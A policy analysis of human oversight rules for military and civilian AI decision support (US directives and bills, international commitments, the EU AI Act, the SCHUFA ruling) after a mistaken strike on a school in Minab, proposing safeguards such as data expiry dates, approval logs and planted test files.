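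President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the text and required it to review the text every year. The memorandum's accountability "pillar", one of four, covers censorship, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties. Commanders must answer for meeting those obligations, but the pillar contains no similar duty about mistaken strikes. The introduction that precedes an analysis by Nguyen and Horowitz for the Council on Foreign Relations describes the memorandum as placing accountability in the military chain of command and not with outside regulators. Like most presidential orders, the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government, so a family from Minab could not rely on it in court.

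### Bills in Congress

Congress may write stricter rules into law. Senator Mark Kelly introduced a bill on human judgment in the use of force, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), on 4 June. The Senate Armed Services Committee then put much of it, along with most of a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, into its draft of the annual defence act. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would require that systems:

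- allow human supervision, and give the people in control adequate data for monitoring;
- include ways to intervene, stop the system or take manual control;
- keep records of the data and logic used in selecting targets.

It would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

The records could help an investigator find out why a program had recommended a school. However, the draft keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the power to stop a system is of little use to an officer who has no reason to doubt it. It also relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

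The House committee's draft would widen the directive's scope to include planning software, but Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, complains that it does not strengthen human oversight of autonomous weapons. The Senate committee's draft could complement it by adding duties to record and intervene. Small Wars Journal reports that the Senate committee approved its version by 18 votes to 9, and that Kelly voted against the whole act despite the AI provisions. None of this was law in early December 2026, when the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) was still a draft.

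### International commitments

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, is broader than the directive because it treats decision support as military AI. The more than fifty states that have endorsed it undertake to train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and guard against automation bias. The states should also be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, and let defence personnel audit its methods and data sources. These commitments address what an approver can know, but they aren't legally binding, and an audit by defence personnel doesn't give outsiders any power to judge a strike.

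The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a United Nations treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. At a review conference in Geneva in November 2026, its 128 parties could not agree to start negotiating a binding treaty on autonomous weapons, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attribute this to opposition from countries including the United States and Russia. The parties agreed to keep talking but left open whether any future measures would be binding.

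Even a strong treaty on such weapons might not have covered the Minab strike, because the missiles did not select the school as a target. In October, Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned of a wider problem, according to Global Issues' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). Geiss said AI is squeezing out human judgement across military work, including intelligence analysis and target identification, and shortening the time between identifying a target and striking it. This can happen even when a human approves every strike.

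In the same month as the Geneva conference, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). In China's version, quoted in *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026), the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

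Requiring human "control" would be much stronger than requiring that a human be "involved". An officer who clicks "approve" without opening the file is involved in the decision, and so is the analyst who entered the wrong label years earlier. People readily agree to a requirement this general. In a poll by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 75 per cent of Americans agreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment and not be left entirely to AI. The American and Israeli armed forces could say they already meet that standard.

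### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (2024) excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. For civilian uses, its Article 14 describes human oversight in more detail than the military rules do. Article 14 applies to "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits. If the housing office were in the EU, its software would probably count as high-risk.

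Suppliers must design these systems so that the person overseeing them can understand their abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs for at least six months. The housing manager who has to clear two hundred files a day could argue that she lacks the necessary support, even though she has the training.

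For some systems that identify people remotely, such as face recognition, Article 14 generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This is a better rule than requiring two signatures, because a second reviewer who copies the first adds very little. National law can exempt police and border authorities if the requirement would be disproportionate.

The Act has weak points too. People can know about automation bias and still defer to a machine, as the experiments on deference suggest. Article 6 also exempts some software that would otherwise be high-risk, as long as it doesn't materially influence the outcome, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. This could cover a program that summarises files, even though its summary may determine what the manager notices. The exemption doesn't apply to programs that profile individuals.

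The Act originally set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

### When a score is the decision

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on whether an input can count as a decision when someone else formally decides. The case, C-634/21, concerned SCHUFA, a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving unfavourable information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that it only supplied information to its customers, who made the decisions.

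European data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. When an exception applies, people must usually still be able to get a human to intervene, give their own point of view and contest the result. If only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to give the applicant any of these protections.

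The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refuse consumer loans in almost all cases where the score is too low. The Court of Justice reasoned that treating such a score as only preparation would leave a gap in people's protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score without knowing how SCHUFA had calculated it, and SCHUFA, which did know, would have no duty to explain.

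The court looked at what recipients did with the score, not at what SCHUFA called it, so the ruling matters for any input that is formally only advice. A supplier can't avoid responsibility by adding "a human makes the final decision" to its contract if people nearly always follow its output. Users have a reason to review cases properly, because otherwise the score counts as the decision and the stricter rules apply.

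The court did not say how strong the influence has to be, and an average across all cases can hide a strong influence on some of them. Suppose a housing office handles 1,000 applications. It refuses 97 of the 100 applicants with a fraud score above 90, and 180 of the other 900 for unrelated reasons. If high and low scores are treated as the machine's output, Douer and Meyer's formula gives the staff a causal responsibility of about 0.79. The staff therefore seem to make most of the difference, even though a high score almost guarantees refusal. A test of whether an organisation draws strongly on a score should look at the people the score counts against.

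A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that the reviewers are careless, since the scores might be right. Under the ruling, the applicant has a right to an explanation and a way to object, whether or not anyone can prove carelessness. The applicant needs these even if the bank's staff were diligent.

The reasoning in *SCHUFA* also applies to American targeting, although the law behind it does not. If officers approve 990 of the 1,000 buildings that a program recommends, the people who chose its data and thresholds have come close to choosing the targets, and should have to explain those choices. The officers are still responsible, much as the lender is in *SCHUFA*, but investigators who question only them will miss the people who can explain the recommendations.

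Secrecy does not always prevent review. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about another credit-scoring company, the same court held that applicants are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how a company used their data. If the company claims that some of this information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the authority or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. A government could similarly show a targeting log to a judge or inspector with a security clearance without publishing it.

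### The rules and the five premises

The table shows which premises each rule addresses on paper. The UN talks have no row because they have not produced a rule.

| Rule | Covers software that only advises? | A person decides | The decision matters | Can know enough | Can refuse | Others can judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Apparently not | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
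| Senate committee's draft | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Political Declaration | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Trump–Xi agreement | Perhaps | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, outside the military | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *SCHUFA* | Yes, outside the military | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |

*SCHUFA* is the only one that asks whether the human decision changes anything in practice. The others mostly require that a person *could* intervene.

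### What would make an approval count

Nine safeguards could make the premises true more often. Armed forces already partly use some of them, but nobody has tested all nine together in targeting. Much of the evidence comes from laboratories, civilian fields or past mistakes.

| Safeguard | Premise it helps | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each stage's output | A person decides | Arguments over who owned what | Past failures |
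| A record of what the approver saw, and for how long | Others can judge | A secret archive to protect | Past inquiries |
| Expiry dates on data | Can know enough | Staff time, and delay if reviews fall behind | Minab, and existing limits on the age of images |
| Independent evidence | Can know enough | Drone time, and sharing secret sources | Experiments, though indirect |
| A power to halt | Can refuse | Missed targets | Little |
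| A limit on the rate of approvals | Can know enough, can refuse | More approvers or fewer strikes | Indirect |
| Measured reversal rates | The decision matters | Time spent on test cases | Similar tests at airports |
| Inquiry outside the chain of command | Others can judge | Secrets shared with outsiders | Transport safety, and past strikes |
| Compensation without proof of fault | Others can judge, in part | Money, and admitting to the strike | Civilian accident schemes |

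The owner of a label such as "missile store" would have to answer for it and have the authority to correct it. If a program produced the label, the owner should be the officer who accepted that program for that use. Ownership would have to pass to someone else when the officer changed jobs. Before Minab, several people reportedly reviewed the school's entry and nobody corrected it, as one would expect if no one owned the entry. Owners would also need staff, because one person responsible for 20,000 entries could not keep them correct and would only be convenient to blame.

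The record should include what the approving officer saw on screen, because the program's data and logic don't show which warnings were visible. It should also include how long each file was open. Nobody checked a file that was open for only two seconds, though one open for ten minutes may also have gone unread. Keeping this log hardly slows a strike, but an enemy who obtained it could learn which sources the force relies on.

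**Expiry dates.** Before Minab, commanders reportedly received warnings that the intelligence was old, but the targets stayed on the list. An expiry date would remove an old entry from the list until someone renewed it. If a command had 20,000 entries that each lasted 180 days, staff would have to renew about 111 a day. At half an hour each, that is 56 hours of work, or seven people working eight-hour days. Halving the period to 90 days would double the staff to fourteen. A large force could manage this, but only if it did the work before the war, because a command that let everything expire would face 10,000 hours of checking in the first week. Staff might also renew entries without checking them, so a renewal should require them to compare a new image with an old one.

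**Independent evidence.** In *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026), Ramos, a former Army Ranger platoon leader, describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. The snipers reported movement and a machine-gun team confirmed it, so Ramos authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos immediately told the commander that the decision and the responsibility were his own.

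In Ramos's account, an identifiable person made the decision, could have refused, and accepted responsibility at once, yet the approval still failed to prevent the mistake. Three inputs agreed, but the snipers and the gunners may have seen the same movement. A useful second source, such as the location of every friendly patrol, would probably have looked different if the first were wrong. Ramos thinks that AI which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but argues strongly against letting it make the decision. A program seems better used to look for contradictions than to add another input in favour.

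**Halting and slowing.** An approver should be able to stop a single strike, and someone should be able to suspend every target that depends on the same bad source. If an old database is found to list a school as a barracks, its other entries need checking before the next wave of attacks. The Senate draft would require a technical means of stopping a system, but protecting the officers who use it from repercussions is harder. A force could check whether approvers who often refuse strikes get worse evaluations than their colleagues. There is little evidence on this from targeting.

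A rate limit applies to each approver and doesn't have to limit the whole force, but a command with too few approvers must find more or strike fewer places that day. The limit gives people time to check but can't make them use it. It would also need an exception for defence against incoming fire, which commanders would be tempted to use for other strikes.

**Measured reversals.** Suppose an officer reverses two of a program's 1,000 recommendations. The program might be excellent, or the officer might not be checking. Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of fake weapons into images of real bags to measure how often screeners notice them. A military force could do the same by adding 50 target files that contain known mistakes. An officer who catches 45 is checking, whatever their usual reversal rate, while one who catches 10 is missing most of them. The software would have to prevent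 planted targets from reaching a crew. The force should reward officers for catching mistakes, not for the number of reversals, or they will start rejecting sound targets.

**Inquiry and compensation.** In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates air crashes independently of the agency that regulates aviation. People suing for damages can't use its reports as evidence, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. A similar body for mistaken strikes would need investigators with security clearances and the power to obtain logs. It would also find it harder to balance families' wish to know who was at fault against investigators' need for frank answers. The US armed forces already address this conflict after aircraft accidents by running a confidential safety investigation and a separate legal one. The Senate's proposed repository could supply useful data, particularly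 on near misses, but it won't be an outside forum if the Pentagon runs it.

Crootof proposes compensation without proof of fault for war, which would give families something without waiting for either investigation. New Zealand has run a national no-fault scheme for accidental injuries since 1974, so governments can administer one in peacetime. Verifying claims in enemy territory would be harder, and a government might have to admit to a strike it would rather keep secret. Payment also doesn't judge who was responsible, so it can't replace finding out what happened.

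### The military objection

Armed forces have good reasons to resist some of this. Trump's memorandum says AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians" and that earlier governments slowed its adoption. It also says competitors use military AI with little regard for human oversight. An enemy that doesn't wait for approvals may shoot first. A program that compares target lists with public maps might have found the school in Minab, and if lawyers and testers took two years to clear it, people could die because of the delay.

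Delay can also kill civilians, so a single review rule for warehouses and mobile launchers would be a mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra review of 1,000 targets prevents two wrong strikes that would each have killed 20 civilians, saving 40 lives. If the targets are warehouses, they will still be there tomorrow and the review takes only staff time. If they are mobile launchers, and the delay lets five of them fire at a city and kill 10 people each, 50 people die, more than the review saves.

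This is a good argument for flexibility about launchers, but it is much weaker for a list of buildings that planners compiled over years for an attack on a date they chose. Most of the safeguards also operate before or after the attack, so owners, logs, expiry dates, test files and outside inquiries add almost no time between spotting a launcher and firing at it. Rate limits and independent evidence are the most likely to slow a strike, and a force could relax them for urgent targets if an officer recorded why.

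The objection is stronger against rules that apply only to AI. If staff had to document every recommendation from a program but could copy an old entry from a spreadsheet without any checks, some would go back to the spreadsheet and lose whatever the program does better. An expiry date on the entry would apply whichever they used.
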